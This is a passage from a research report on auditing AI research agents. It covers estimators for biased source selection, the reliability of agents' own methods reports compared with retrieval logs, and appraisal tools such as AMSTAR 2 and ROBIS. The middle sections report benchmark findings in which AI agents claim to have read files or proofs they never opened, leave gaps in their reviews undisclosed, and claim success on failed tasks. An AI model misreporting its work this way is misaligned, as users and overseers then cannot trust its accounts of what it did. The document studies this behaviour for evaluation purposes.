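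CESS estimates the pool average from the documents the agent read and the probability that it selected each one. Pollsters use the same principle. If a poll is four times as likely to reach a pensioner as a student, each student's answer should count four times as much.

Suppose a pool has four documents and the agent reads one.

| Document | Score | Probability that the agent reads it | Score divided by 4 × probability |
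|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0.4 | +0.625 |
| B | +1 | 0.4 | +0.625 |
| C | −1 | 0.1 | −2.5 |
| D | −1 | 0.1 | −2.5 |

The pool average is 0, but the expected Opened Mean is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.6. The weighted scores in the last column give an expected result of 0.8 × 0.625 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0, which matches the pool average.

The full estimator adds a prediction for each document, made before the search from information such as its visible features:

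θ̂ = *m̄* + (1/*K*) Σₜ (*Y*ₜ − *m*ₜ) / (*N* *p*ₜ *s*ₜ)

Here *m̄* is the average predicted score over the whole pool, and *K* is the maximum number of rounds. The sum runs over the rounds that took place. The document read in round *t* has score *Y*ₜ and predicted score *m*ₜ, and the agent had probability *p*ₜ of selecting it. The probability that the search lasts until round *t* is *s*ₜ. If an agent has an even chance of stopping before its second document, that document counts double to make up for the runs that stopped before reading it.

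The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many runs equals the pool's average score. In each round, the agent selects document *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and the estimator divides that document's prediction error by *Np*ᵢ. The two probabilities cancel, so the expected correction is the average prediction error over the pool. Adding that average error to the average prediction gives the average score.

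This holds even if the predictions are poor. In the example, predictions of +0.8 for A and B and −0.8 for C and D would give an estimate of either 0.125 or −0.5. A prediction of +0.5 for all four would give about 0.81 or −3.25. Both pairs of estimates average 0 over many runs, but the estimate from a single run is much closer to the truth when the predictions are good.

The proof requires that the predictions are made before the search and that the logged probabilities are the ones the system used. Every document must also have some chance of being selected in every round, and every round must have some chance of taking place. An agent must therefore be able to select a document it has already read, which ordinary agents have little reason to do.

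An auditor usually has only one run, and in the example with no predictions that run gives either 0.625 or −2.5. The second number is not even on the scale. CESS therefore shrinks the result towards the average prediction and cuts off anything outside the range from −1 to +1:

θ̂(CESS) = clip[*m̄* + λ(θ̂ − *m̄*)]

With λ = 0.5 and an average prediction of 0, the two possible results become 0.3125 and −1. They average 0.05, so the method introduces a small bias but makes the results less extreme. If the average prediction were wrong, shrinkage would also pull the estimate towards that wrong value. For their main test, Xiao and colleagues used separate questions to choose λ values of about 0.55.

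### Documents the agent could not reach

Weighting cannot help with a document that the agent had no chance of reading. For example, *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a system for automated meta-analysis that recovered five of the seven studies in a published analysis. The system missed one study because its search never found it and the other because it could not download the PDF.

In such cases, CESS reports a range. If a share ρ of the pool is unreachable and the rest averages θ₊, the pool average must lie between (1 − ρ)θ₊ − ρ and (1 − ρ)θ₊ + ρ. Suppose a fifth of the pool is unreachable and the rest averages 0.4. The reachable documents contribute 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the others can change the total by at most 0.2 either way, so the pool average is between 0.12 and 0.52. An auditor could conclude that the pool favours mattress covers, but not by how much. If the reachable documents averaged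 0.2, the range would be −0.04 to 0.36, and the auditor could not tell whether the pool favours or opposes the covers.

The range is twice as wide as the missing share, so it quickly becomes uninformative as that share grows. In one simulation by Xiao and colleagues, the agent could reach only 3.6% of the documents on average. The ranges contained the correct value in all 16,000 cases, but they would have covered about 96% of the scale. The calculation also treats θ₊ as known, but an auditor normally has to estimate it from a few documents.

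### Tests of the method

The main test used 200 questions and 3,169 studies from MS2, a dataset based on medical systematic reviews. Two fairly small models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, searched each question's pool of studies for four rounds with the documents in their original order, with supporting evidence first, and with opposing evidence first. A second test used Open Deep Research, a public agent, on 36 debatable claims from the PERSPECTRUM dataset. This test produced 216 runs, and the main analysis used the first two documents from each.

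The table gives the average error against the pool average and how the estimate changed when supporting documents came first instead of opposing ones.

| Estimate | MS2: error | MS2: change with order | Public agent: error | Public agent: change with order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened Mean | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Predictions alone | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Correction without shrinkage | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.305 | 0.149 |
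| CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

Compared with the Opened Mean, CESS reduced the error by 9.2% on MS2 and by 60.1% with the public agent. It also reduced sensitivity to document order, by 39.4% and 87.2% respectively.

The other rows make these results less impressive. On MS2, the unshrunk correction was less accurate than the Opened Mean, even though only the correction is unbiased in theory. With the public agent, the predictions alone cut the error by 58% without using anything the agent read. The correction therefore added very little accuracy, which is unsurprising because two documents are a poor guide to a whole pool.

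Simpler methods sometimes did better than CESS. Xiao and colleagues ran a test on the same 36 claims with searches of up to ten rounds. Moving the Opened Mean three-quarters of the way towards the average answer on other questions gave an error of 0.243, compared with 0.310 for CESS, although CESS was less sensitive to order. CESS also put the evidence in the wrong category (positive, neutral or negative) in 52% of cases, compared with 42% for the Opened Mean.

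They also compared CESS with simple shrinkage across 28 combinations of dataset, model and other settings. When the two methods had equal error, CESS was less sensitive to order in ten combinations and more sensitive in none. When the methods were equally sensitive to order, CESS had lower error in three combinations and higher error in ten. The remaining comparisons showed no detectable difference. The strongest argument for CESS is therefore that it makes an estimate depend less on which documents came first. The evidence that it makes the estimate more accurate is much weaker.

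### Correcting an estimate and measuring a search policy

A user who asks about mattress covers wants to know what the evidence supports, and CESS addresses only that question. A developer may want to know whether the agent's search method biases which sources it reads.

Suppose a second agent searches the four-document pool with the opposite preferences, selecting A and B with probability 0.1 each and C and D with probability 0.4 each. Its expected Opened Mean is −0.6, compared with 0.6 for the first agent, so the choice of agent shifts the expected mean by 1.2. The unshrunk correction has an expected value of 0 for both agents, so the expected difference between their corrected estimates is also 0. A developer who used that difference to compare the agents would conclude that they searched alike. Xiao and colleagues prove that any estimator that recovers the same pool average under every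 search policy has the same expected value for any two policies, however differently they select documents.

To measure a policy's effect, a developer has to change the policy and rerun the search. Xiao and colleagues did this with 200 MS2 questions and two models. They varied how documents were selected (by the agent or by a uniform random draw) and when the search stopped (when the agent decided or after ten rounds). They ran each of the four combinations three times per question and model, for a total of 4,800 runs.

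The effect of the agent's selection was moderately consistent across repeats, with a reliability of about 0.68 (1 is perfect). The effect of its stopping decisions was inconsistent, with a reliability of about 0.10, so a developer who ran each question only once would learn little about stopping. Differences between CESS estimates correlated only weakly with the measured effects of selection (0.27 and 0.24). Noisy estimates could also produce such low correlations, so the proof supports the distinction better than the experiment does.

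### Pools, probabilities and equal weights

CESS requires a known pool, which the open web does not provide. For the test with the public agent, Xiao and colleagues replaced its search tool with one that covered only the PERSPECTRUM documents. An auditor of an ordinary search could use all the saved results as the pool, including the 60 unopened ones in the earlier mattress-cover example. That would show whether the agent chose fairly among its results but not whether its queries were fair. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) calls the failure to consider a paper at all "a completely silent bias", and no calculation on the saved results can detect this bias.

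The method also needs the probability of each selection. In the experiments, the search software drew documents at random with known probabilities, and every document had at least a small chance. Commercial agents usually choose pages from a short ranked list, and a log of the pages they opened does not show how likely they were to open the others. Developers could build the random draw into an agent for audits, but the agent would then have to read some irrelevant pages, and the software, not the agent, would have to record the probabilities.

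Every document counts equally in the published tests. A trial with seven patients in each group has the same weight as one with a thousand, and three news stories about one trial count three times. The MS2 scores record only whether an outcome significantly rose or fell, not by how much. CESS allows other weights if the auditor fixes them in advance, but then someone has to judge the quality of each study, and trained reviewers often disagree.

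Equal weighting can penalise good research. Suppose a pool contains 20 trials in which patients knew they had mattress covers and reported fewer symptoms, and five well-blinded trials that found no benefit. If an agent sensibly concentrated on the blinded trials, its result would differ from the pool average, and CESS would pull it back towards the weaker evidence. A pool can also be slanted before the search begins if unfavourable trials were never published.

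If the pool is small enough to score completely, an auditor can calculate its average directly and compare it with the Opened Mean, without using CESS. The trials in existing systematic reviews would make suitable pools. Developers can also test for order effects without logging probabilities, by running an agent twice on the same pool, once with favourable trials first and once with unfavourable trials first. If its answer about mattress covers changes, they know that document order affected it.

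## Is an AI's own account of its search true?

Auditors have to establish what an agent read before they can assess its choice of sources. The agent can describe its search in a methods report, or the software around it can keep a retrieval log of every query, result and page. Users who get either record normally get the agent's description.

### Methods reports and retrieval logs

The agent in the earlier mattress-cover example saw 75 different results and opened 13 pages. If a user asks how it searched, it might reply that it "reviewed 75 studies". A language model writes that sentence the way it writes the rest of its answer, by producing plausible text from what is in its context. That context usually includes the record of its searches, so the model could count the pages, but nothing ensures that it does. It may also describe a step that it planned and never took, or leave out a query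 that failed. In a long task, the software may shorten earlier context to save space, and the model then has to describe pages that are no longer there. Even totals that agents write down as they work can become inaccurate, as they did in PARIS.

A log avoids these mistakes because ordinary software adds an entry whenever it runs a search or opens a page. But a log can still be incomplete or misleading. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system for tracing agents' work that keeps a full copy of each session, because the component that records events may not record every tool the agent uses. An agent may also pass part of a search to subagents, which are other AI agents it directs, and their queries may be logged in separate files. A log can record that a page loaded when the agent received only a cookie notice. Developers also have to keep the log where the agent cannot alter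 it.

The log is the better source for queries, dates and counts. It does not record why the agent chose its selection criteria or stopped when it did, so a methods report is still useful. Readers can check the report's factual statements against the log.

### OverclaimBench

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) makes this comparison for 12 models, including Claude Fable 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its test, OverclaimBench, which appeared in September 2026, gives an agent a folder of files to review and asks for a one-page brief that includes how the agent scoped its review.

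The five tasks are a security audit of a billing service, a review of an infrastructure configuration, a decision on whether to release a payments program, a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a work plan based on 519 documents from a software team. Each folder contains one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm whose response is switched off. The prompts did not encourage the agents to lie, and nothing prevented them from finishing. Smyth and colleagues confirmed that every folder would fit in the context of each of the eight proprietary models.

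An agent overclaims if it reports work that its own record shows it did not do. To measure this, Smyth and colleagues found the lines in each file that appear in no other file. They counted a file as touched if at least one of those lines entered the context of the agent or a subagent. This rule is lenient, since a 200-line file counts as touched even if the agent saw only one such line in a search result.

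Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. In 774 of them (67.9%), the agent did not touch every file. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the report from each of these 774 runs with the list of files the agent had touched and classified what the report disclosed.

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews | Planted defects missed |
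|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | – | 32.4% |
| Missed files but claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |
| Missed files and left the gap undisclosed | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Missed files and disclosed it | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |

In the most extreme example that Smyth and colleagues print, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Claude Opus 5 touched 175 of the 221 files in the payments program, said it had read all 221, and missed a defect in one of the other 46. But in another run, Opus 5 found two of the three defects and reported that it had read 74 of the proofs line by line. It described most of the unread ones as "the main gap in what I'm telling you", so a user could tell where to look next.

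The models misled in different ways. Grok 4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in 10% of its incomplete runs, but did not disclose the gap in 66%. Opus 5 made a false claim in 59% of its incomplete runs and disclosed the gap in the rest. Within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models were no more candid about incomplete reviews than the others.

The lenient rule probably makes the agents look better than they were. Of the runs that touched every file, 18% read less than half of the lines. One GPT-5.6 run touched all 240 proofs but read only 57% of their lines, and then said it had read them all. OverclaimBench does not count this as an overclaim.

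The undisclosed gaps are more open to dispute. One GPT-5.6 agent wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but compiling a file does not show its contents to the model, and the agent never opened 85 of them. Some readers would call that misleading and others merely incomplete. When Smyth and colleagues repeated the classification eight times, all eight verdicts agreed for 91% of the incomplete runs. Most disagreements were over whether a report made a false claim or only failed to mention the gap, so the combined figure of 80.4% is more reliable than the split between the two categories. Repeated judging tests only consistency, however, and the judge could still be consistently too strict or too lenient.

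The figures for missed defects also need careful interpretation because they pool five tasks of different difficulty. The candid runs missed the most defects partly because many of those runs came from the proof review, where defects were hard to spot. Differences between tasks may also explain some of the gap between 58.2% and 32.4%. Even so, reading clearly mattered, since agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had read all the evidence and 1.8% of the rest.

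### The effect of subagents

An obvious remedy for incomplete reading is to divide the work among subagents. Smyth and colleagues tested this with six of the models in 1,200 further runs, requiring subagents in half and prohibiting them in the other half. In the table, a review is counted as misleading if it is incomplete and either claims to be complete or does not disclose the gap. The counts in the last two rows are calculated from the published percentages.

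| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews that misled | 276 (80.7%) | 183 (93.8%) |
| Incomplete reviews that disclosed the gap | 66 | 12 |

Subagents improved the reviews and reduced the number of misleading ones by about a third. But a larger share of the reviews that remained incomplete were misleading. This increase came from the Claude models, since nearly all of the GPT models' incomplete reviews were already misleading. One possible reason is that the main agent receives only what its subagents report. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. The remaining gaps were also smaller on average, perhaps making them harder to notice.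 A deep research agent that uses subagents could have the same problem, and a combined log of all their page visits would reveal it.

### From file reviews to other tasks

OverclaimBench tests file reviews, not literature searches. An agent can list every file in a folder, so "I read everything" has a definite meaning there, but the web has no such list. A search agent can still make a specific false claim, such as saying it read all 13 papers in full when it received only the abstracts of six. OverclaimBench does not show how often that happens. Smyth and colleagues also chose large folders with scattered evidence because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaims, so the rates apply to demanding work. They developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between companies.

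Other tests confirm that the rate depends heavily on the task. Advani, in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 attempts at simulated customer service. When agents failed at airline and retail tasks, they claimed success in 45% to 48% of cases. In telecoms tasks, where the customer also carries out some of the steps, the figure was 3%. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that handle long cases on behalf of patients. Two people labelled the agents' closing summaries without knowing which runs had succeeded. Of 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) came from runs that had not achieved every required outcome. This is well below the 80% in OverclaimBench, but the 32% is a share of completion claims, whereas the 80% is the share of reports on incomplete work that concealed that it was incomplete.

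### Search agents that stop early

An agent can also give a false account of its search because it has misjudged its progress. *When Is Enough Not Enough?* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 215 questions whose answers must meet at least three separate conditions. For example, someone might ask for a trial of mattress covers that studied children, lasted at least a year and measured use of medication. An agent that confirms the first two conditions may assume the third is met and answer.

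For each condition, an evaluating model recorded whether the search results supported it and whether the agent seemed to believe it was met. Ko and colleagues called an answer underverified if the agent stopped when its search results contradicted at least one condition or gave no support for it. The rate of underverified answers ranged from 52% to 95% across the ten agents they tested. People who checked a sample of the evaluating model's verdicts agreed with 93% of them.

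Some agents asserted that a condition was met without having found any evidence, and others overlooked evidence against it. Some repeated similar searches without learning anything new, and many never addressed one of the conditions. An underverified answer can still be correct, because a model may know a fact from its training. The most accurate agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, gave correct but underverified answers to 19% of the questions. A methods report would have been false if it listed these answers as confirmed by searching.

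Shopping agents show a similar weakness. *CAVEAT* (2026) reviewed 200 of their searches and found that agents often said they had searched enough, whether or not they had found the best product. On a harder set of tasks, one version of GPT-5.6 failed 50 times, each time after stopping on the first of 88 pages of results. An agent's statement that it has searched enough is therefore poor evidence that it has. Readers could learn more from a log, for example by checking whether the agent's last few queries were still finding new trials.

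Ko and colleagues also tried giving agents an external list of which conditions the evidence supported. A model updated the list after each step, and the agent saw it before the next one. For one agent built on a 120-billion-parameter model, this lowered the share of underverified answers from 76.3% to 49.8% and raised accuracy from 39.1% to 50.7%. Forcing the same agent to search for longer without the list lowered the underverified share almost as much, to 52.9%, but accuracy rose only to 41.3%, and the agent took about 70 steps instead of 42. The list hardly helped Tongyi DeepResearch, whose underverified share went from 52.1% to 51.4%, possibly in part because a smaller model kept the list in that test.

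### Report content with no visible source

The closest evidence on deep research reports themselves comes from *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark of 13 systems by MiroMind, a company that makes research agents. A judging model breaks the record of each system's research into steps and extracts the main findings. It then scores how fully the report includes those findings and how well the report's conclusions can be traced to the recorded research. The table gives five systems' scores out of 100 on 70 text-only tasks.

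| System | Findings that reach the report | Report content traceable to the research |
|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-H1 | 87.0 | 63.3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 83.6 | 59.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 Research | 81.0 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Research | 72.9 | 50.6 |
| Doubao Deep Research | 65.7 | 36.8 |

All 13 systems scored lower for traceability, by 20 to 34 points. They usually passed on what they had found but also added material with no clear origin in the record. A model assigned these scores, so a score of 63.3 does not mean that 63.3% of the statements were traceable. MiroMind's own system came first, which is a reason for caution about the ranking, but less so about the gap, since it appears in every system.

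The scores do not show where the extra material came from. The model may have invented it, recalled it from training or inferred it from the sources. The record may also have been incomplete, because *MiroEval* depends on the traces that each product makes available, and a company may show users only part of what the agent did. An auditor with a full retrieval log could at least rule out missing steps. Without one, the auditor cannot distinguish a page that the agent read but the product did not show from a page that never existed.

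### Linking each claim to its evidence

The evidence for a sentence may be hard to find in a log of several hundred entries. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose that agents instead link every important claim to the passages that support it, which they call claim-level auditability. They define four measures, and their example is an invented report on mattress covers with five claims and six citations.

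| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Share of claims with a complete path back to sources | 4 of 5, or 0.8 |
| Provenance soundness | Share of citations in which the source supports the claim | 3 of 6, or 0.5 |
| Contradiction transparency | Share of conflicts between the sources that the report discloses | 1 of 2, or 0.5 |
| Audit effort | Average time an expert needs to verify a claim | 3 minutes |

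The first two measures can give different results, because a claim may have a complete path to a real paper that does not support it. To calculate soundness, a model scores how strongly each source implies the claim, from 0 to 1, and counts the citation as valid if the score exceeds a set threshold. The third measure counts only conflicts among the sources the agent retrieved, so it can miss a slanted search. If an agent retrieved eight favourable trials and no others, there would be no conflicts to disclose.

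Rasheed and colleagues argue, without testing the idea in an experiment, that the record should include the reasoning that connects sources to claims, because a log of actions records what an agent did but not why. Including the reasoning would make a report easier to follow. But if the model writes down its own reasoning, that part of the record is also the model's account of itself and may be wrong in the same ways as a methods report.

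A standard format for such records already exists. *PROV Primer* introduces PROV, a model for describing the people, things and processes behind a piece of data, which has been formally endorsed by W3C, the web standards body. PROV records consist of entities, activities and agents. In a search about mattress covers, a saved page would be an entity, opening it an activity, and the AI the agent. A shared format would let an auditor use the same software on records from different companies. However, according to the documentation for prov, a programming library that implements the standard, PROV describes what somebody asserts, and two conflicting accounts can both be valid. A false history written by a model would therefore satisfy the standard as well as a true one written by software. Rasheed and colleagues add that PROV can link a report to a paper without recording whether the paper supports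 a particular claim.

LEDGER runs alongside an unmodified agent and copies its messages, tool calls and outputs into fixed records. A second model then groups these records into steps and adds labelled links between them, such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from a conclusion and follow the links back to the original output.

Kim and colleagues tried LEDGER on two tasks. In the first, an agent analysed air-quality data, and LEDGER linked the agent's conclusions through a plot and tables to the source file, including a failed script and its repair. In the second, an agent added a function to a software library. Its final message reported one passing test run, while the trace showed which behaviour each test had covered. Neither task was a literature search, and neither demonstration had a comparison group. Kim and colleagues also warn that the second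 model's groupings and links can be wrong or incomplete, so they keep the original records visible beside them.

Such links tend to fail where the AI's notes misreport the source, as a human check of another system shows. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an AI that reviews scientific papers and logs evidence as it reads. Two people examined 120 of its review points. The cited log entries supported 98.3% of the points, but only 87.2% of the entries were faithful to the paper. For example, the AI had misread tables or recorded interpretations that the results did not support. Because the log consisted of the AI's own notes, an auditor who checked only the log would have missed most of the errors. Links should therefore lead to the saved text of the source rather than to the AI's notes about it.

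Numbers are easier to link reliably to their sources than interpretations are. *VeriGraph* (2026) links each number in a data report to the calculation that produced it. Its example is a report on card payments with about 20 numbers, and a reviewer checking any of them would otherwise have to recalculate it from the raw log. The same method would suit the counts in a methods report, which software could fill in from the search log.

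*AutoResearch* (2026) sets out an experiment that could test whether these links help people find errors. In it, 15 to 30 people audit an agent's output with and without a trace from claims to evidence. In each task, one piece of evidence has become invalid since the agent drafted its report, and the main outcome is how many outdated statements the auditor misses. The participants know that every task contains a fault, so they would probably search harder than an ordinary reader.

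### What a complete log leaves open

A log can show that a page's text reached the model, but not that the model took it in. In OverclaimBench, agents left about one in six defects unreported even though all the evidence was in their context. Smyth and colleagues studied how this happens by giving a model a single defective proof to approve. In runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change, and found nothing wrong. It also stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none, so it seems to have described the proof it expected to see.

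The same could happen with a trial. An agent might open a paper in which mattress covers made no difference and summarise it as though the covers had helped, because most of the other papers reported a benefit. The log would correctly show that the agent had opened the paper and received the full text. Somebody would have to compare the summary with the saved page to find the error.

Reasons for exclusions are even harder to check. Suppose the log shows that the agent opened an unfavourable trial and never cited it. The agent may have judged the trial too small, mistaken it for a duplicate, lost track of it among later pages or left it out because it contradicted the conclusion. The log entry would be the same in each case. Even if the log included a reason, a developer would still have to test it by editing the saved copy and running the model again.

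## Could raters audit a report of search and exclusions?

A rater who has both a methods report and a log still has to decide whether the search was good enough and the exclusions were fair. Appraisers of systematic reviews make the same judgments when they use AMSTAR 2 or ROBIS. Both checklists were designed with human reviewers in mind, but a rater could apply either one to an AI synthesis.

### AMSTAR 2

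*AMSTAR 2* (Shea, Reeves and colleagues, 2017) is a 16-item checklist for appraising systematic reviews of health care treatments, expanded from an 11-item checklist from 2007. An appraiser answers "yes" or "no" to each item, and some items also allow "partial yes". Shea and colleagues treat seven of the items as critical because a failure on any of them can undermine the review's conclusions.

| Critical item | What the appraiser checks |
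|---|---|
| 2 | Whether the team fixed its methods in advance and justified any departures |
| 4 | Whether the search was comprehensive |
| 7 | Whether the team listed the excluded studies and justified each exclusion |
| 9 | Whether it assessed risk of bias in the included studies properly |
| 11 | Whether it used suitable methods to pool the results |
| 13 | Whether it took risk of bias into account when interpreting the results |
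| 15 | Whether it looked for signs of unpublished results and discussed their likely effect |

The other nine items cover the review's question, its choice of study designs, duplicate screening, duplicate data extraction, the description of the included studies, who funded those studies, the effect of risk of bias on the pooled result, differences between the studies' results, and the reviewers' own funding and interests.

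The overall rating measures confidence in the review's results. A review rates "high" if it has at most one non-critical weakness, and "moderate" if it has more than one. One critical flaw lowers the rating to "low", and two or more lower it to "critically low", however good the rest of the review is. Shea and colleagues advise against adding up the items, because a review with a very poor search could still score 15 out of 16. Appraisers may choose different critical items before they begin. For example, the search matters less when a team pools a known set of trials.

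### ROBIS

*ROBIS* (Whiting, Savović and colleagues, 2016) has the narrower purpose of judging whether flaws in how a review was done have distorted its results or conclusions. It has three phases. In the first, which is optional, appraisers compare the review's question with the one they want answered. In the second, they examine four domains: the eligibility criteria, the identification and selection of studies, data collection and appraisal, and the synthesis. For each domain, they answer signalling questions with the same five options as in RoB 2, from "yes" to "no information", and then rate the level of concern as low, high or unclear.

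In the third phase, assessors judge the whole review, using three more signalling questions. Did the reviewers deal with the concerns from the second phase when they interpreted their findings? Did they consider how relevant the studies were to their question? Did they avoid stressing results just because those results were statistically significant? A review can have a low risk of bias even if every trial in it has a high risk, provided the reviewers drew suitably cautious conclusions.

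### One synthesis under both tools

Suppose an agent has written a synthesis on whether mattress covers help adults whose asthma reacts to dust mites. Before the search, its software saved a dated plan with three outcomes: symptoms, lung function and medication use. The agent searched three databases and a trial register and found 1,026 different records. Two models from different developers screened every record and extracted the data separately. They rejected 1,000 records on title and abstract and 14 after reading the full text. The report lists those 14 with reasons.

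The remaining 12 were randomised trials. Symptoms showed a small but statistically significant improvement with covers, while lung function and medication use did not change. In the discussion, the agent warns that most patients knew whether they had a cover, which may have influenced their symptom ratings. It doesn't disclose who funded the trials or the synthesis. It concludes that mattress covers are an effective treatment for asthma.

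| Feature of the synthesis | AMSTAR 2 | ROBIS |
|---|---|---|
| Dated plan with criteria and outcomes | Item 2: yes | Eligibility criteria: low concern |
| Full searches of four sources | Item 4: yes | Identification and selection: low concern |
| Named list of the 14 papers excluded after full reading | Item 7: yes | No question |
| Risk-of-bias ratings for each trial | Item 9: yes | Data collection and appraisal: low concern |
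| Suitable pooling, with a check for missing trials | Items 11 and 15: yes | Synthesis: low concern |
| Warning that patients knew their treatment | Item 13: yes | Third phase, concerns addressed: yes |
| No funding information | Items 10 and 16: no | No question |
| Conclusion based on the one significant outcome | No item | Third phase, significance not overstressed: no |
| Overall | Moderate confidence | High risk of bias |

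The conclusion claims more than the findings support, since two of the three planned outcomes showed no benefit. The third phase of ROBIS covers this problem, but item 13 of AMSTAR 2 does not, because that item concerns only whether the agent considered the trials' risk of bias, which it did. If the agent had reported only the number of papers, 14, without naming them, the AMSTAR 2 rating would have fallen to "low". If it had also lacked a dated plan, the rating would have fallen to "critically low". ROBIS includes no question about the missing names, although an appraiser using it would know less about how the agent selected its studies.

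An appraiser might also refuse to count two models as independent screeners, because models often make the same mistakes. That would add two more non-critical weaknesses under AMSTAR 2. The rating could stay at "moderate", but Shea and colleagues allow appraisers to lower it when such weaknesses accumulate.

Opposite verdicts like these occur in practice. In *Exploring the methodological quality and risk of bias in 200 systematic reviews*, Lunny, Jain and colleagues (2025) applied AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS to 200 reviews and got opposite overall ratings for 18 of them (9%). The two tools mostly assess the same things, and the conflicts came from items that only one of them has. Only ROBIS has a question about spin in the conclusions, while the items on the excluded-studies list, the funding of the included studies and the reviewers' interests are only in AMSTAR 2. A rater who wants to check both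 the exclusions and the conclusion therefore needs items from both tools.

ROBIS also requires more knowledge of the subject. *Guidance to Best Tools and Practices for Systematic Reviews* suggests that it works best for appraisers who know something about the review's topic, because they can tell whether a missing step would have affected the findings. In the invented synthesis, a rater who didn't know that medication use matters to patients with asthma might accept the conclusion.

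### Agreement between appraisers

Studies of how well appraisers agree have produced very different results.

| Appraisers | Reviews | AMSTAR 2 | ROBIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pairs, in Shea and colleagues | 54 | 46 of 50 kappas moderate or better | – |
| One pair, in Whiting and colleagues | 8 | – | Same rating in 65% of domains |
| Four reviewers, in a study that Lunny and colleagues cite | 30 | Kappa 0.30 | Kappa 0.28 |
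| One calibrated pair, in Galdino-Santos and colleagues | 26 | Kappa 0.81 | Kappa 0.89 |

The last pair had practised on five other reviews for each tool and resolved their disagreements with a senior colleague before they began. Their high kappas show that two people who have agreed on an interpretation can apply it consistently. Another pair might have agreed on a different interpretation, so the four reviewers' results are probably a better guide to what raters in separate places would achieve.

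Lunny and colleagues recruited 27 volunteers with experience of systematic reviews, trained them, and gave them written rules for ambiguous items. The volunteers had to support every answer with a quotation. Senior assessors then checked most of the work and agreed with the volunteers more than 70% of the time on three-quarters of the items. This figure is not corrected for chance agreement, and Lunny and colleagues describe it as an upper bound. Agreement was lowest, at just under 60%, on whether the search was comprehensive and used suitable sources. This is a problem for auditing AI searches this way, because raters would mainly want to know whether the search was adequate.

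Appraisal is also slow. In tests by Shea and colleagues, AMSTAR 2 took 15 to 32 minutes, not counting the time to read the review. Lunny and colleagues' volunteers took a median of 51 minutes for AMSTAR 2 and 64 for ROBIS, also excluding reading time. They took longer partly because they had to find quotations. *A comparison of two assessment tools used in overviews of systematic reviews* describes an earlier study with mean times of 18 and 16 minutes, but with huge variation between reviewers. Lunny and colleagues' volunteers got faster with practice, and their times levelled off after about five assessments with AMSTAR 2 and 12 with ROBIS. At 51 minutes each, appraising 100 AI syntheses once would take 85 hours.

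### The review or its write-up

Most published reviews do badly on these tools. Lunny and colleagues rated 125 of their 200 reviews (62.5%) critically low on AMSTAR 2 and another 21 low. On ROBIS, 162 (81%) had a high risk of bias. Published reviews in general probably do worse, because the sample included 68 Cochrane reviews, a far larger share than in the literature as a whole. Of the 132 non-Cochrane reviews, 130 rated low or critically low on AMSTAR 2. However, more than a quarter of the sample were reviews of disease prevalence, which AMSTAR 2 was not intended to assess, and most of the sample dated from before the tool was widely used. *Assessing the methodologic quality of systematic reviews using generative large language models* (Yao, Ergun and colleagues, 2025) builds on a separate study of urology journals, in which 2.3% of reviews rated high and 3.5% moderate.

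Some of these low ratings reflect what the reviewers reported rather than what they did. Under AMSTAR 2, an appraiser who finds no information on an item has to answer "no". A team that planned its review carefully and kept a perfect list of excluded studies would still get a critically low rating if it published neither the plan nor the list. Lunny and colleagues found that more than half of the reviews they examined left out information that the tools require, which made a full assessment impossible. The rule is reasonable because readers can't rely on a step that nobody reports, but a low rating doesn't prove that the team did bad work.

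ROBIS lets appraisers answer "no information", but they may handle missing information differently. This explained some of the disagreements in Whiting and colleagues' pilot, where two appraisers disagreed on 14 of 40 domain ratings. In ten of the 14, one appraiser had chosen "unclear". The two agreed much more often on Cochrane reviews, which usually describe their methods at greater length.

A detailed description by human reviewers is at least some evidence of careful work, because writing one takes effort and a false one is misconduct. A language model can write a fluent account of duplicate screening whether or not any took place, and agents do claim to have read files they never opened. An AI could therefore get a high AMSTAR 2 rating for a search it did not do. Shea and colleagues foresaw part of this problem with human reviewers, warning that good reporting may reflect skill at writing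 and asking for independent verification that the protocol existed.

Raters of AI syntheses could extend that requirement to other items. If the software keeps a full log, they can check the date of the plan, the queries, two screeners' separate decisions and the exclusion list without relying on the agent's description. Those records cover items 2, 4, 5 and 7, three of which are critical. Someone would still have to judge whether the queries were good and the exclusions right, and the items on risk of bias and pooling require judgement throughout.

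### Librarians as extra reviewers

If checking a search mostly takes expertise, adding an expert should help. *Improving peer review of systematic reviews and related review types* (2025) reports a randomised trial of this idea at The BMJ, BMJ Open and BMJ Medicine. Of the 2,670 manuscripts the journals sent for peer review between January and September 2023, 400 were eligible systematic reviews or similar papers. The researchers randomly assigned these to two groups. One group went through the usual peer review. For the other, the journal also invited a librarian or information specialist, who received the standard reviewer instructions.

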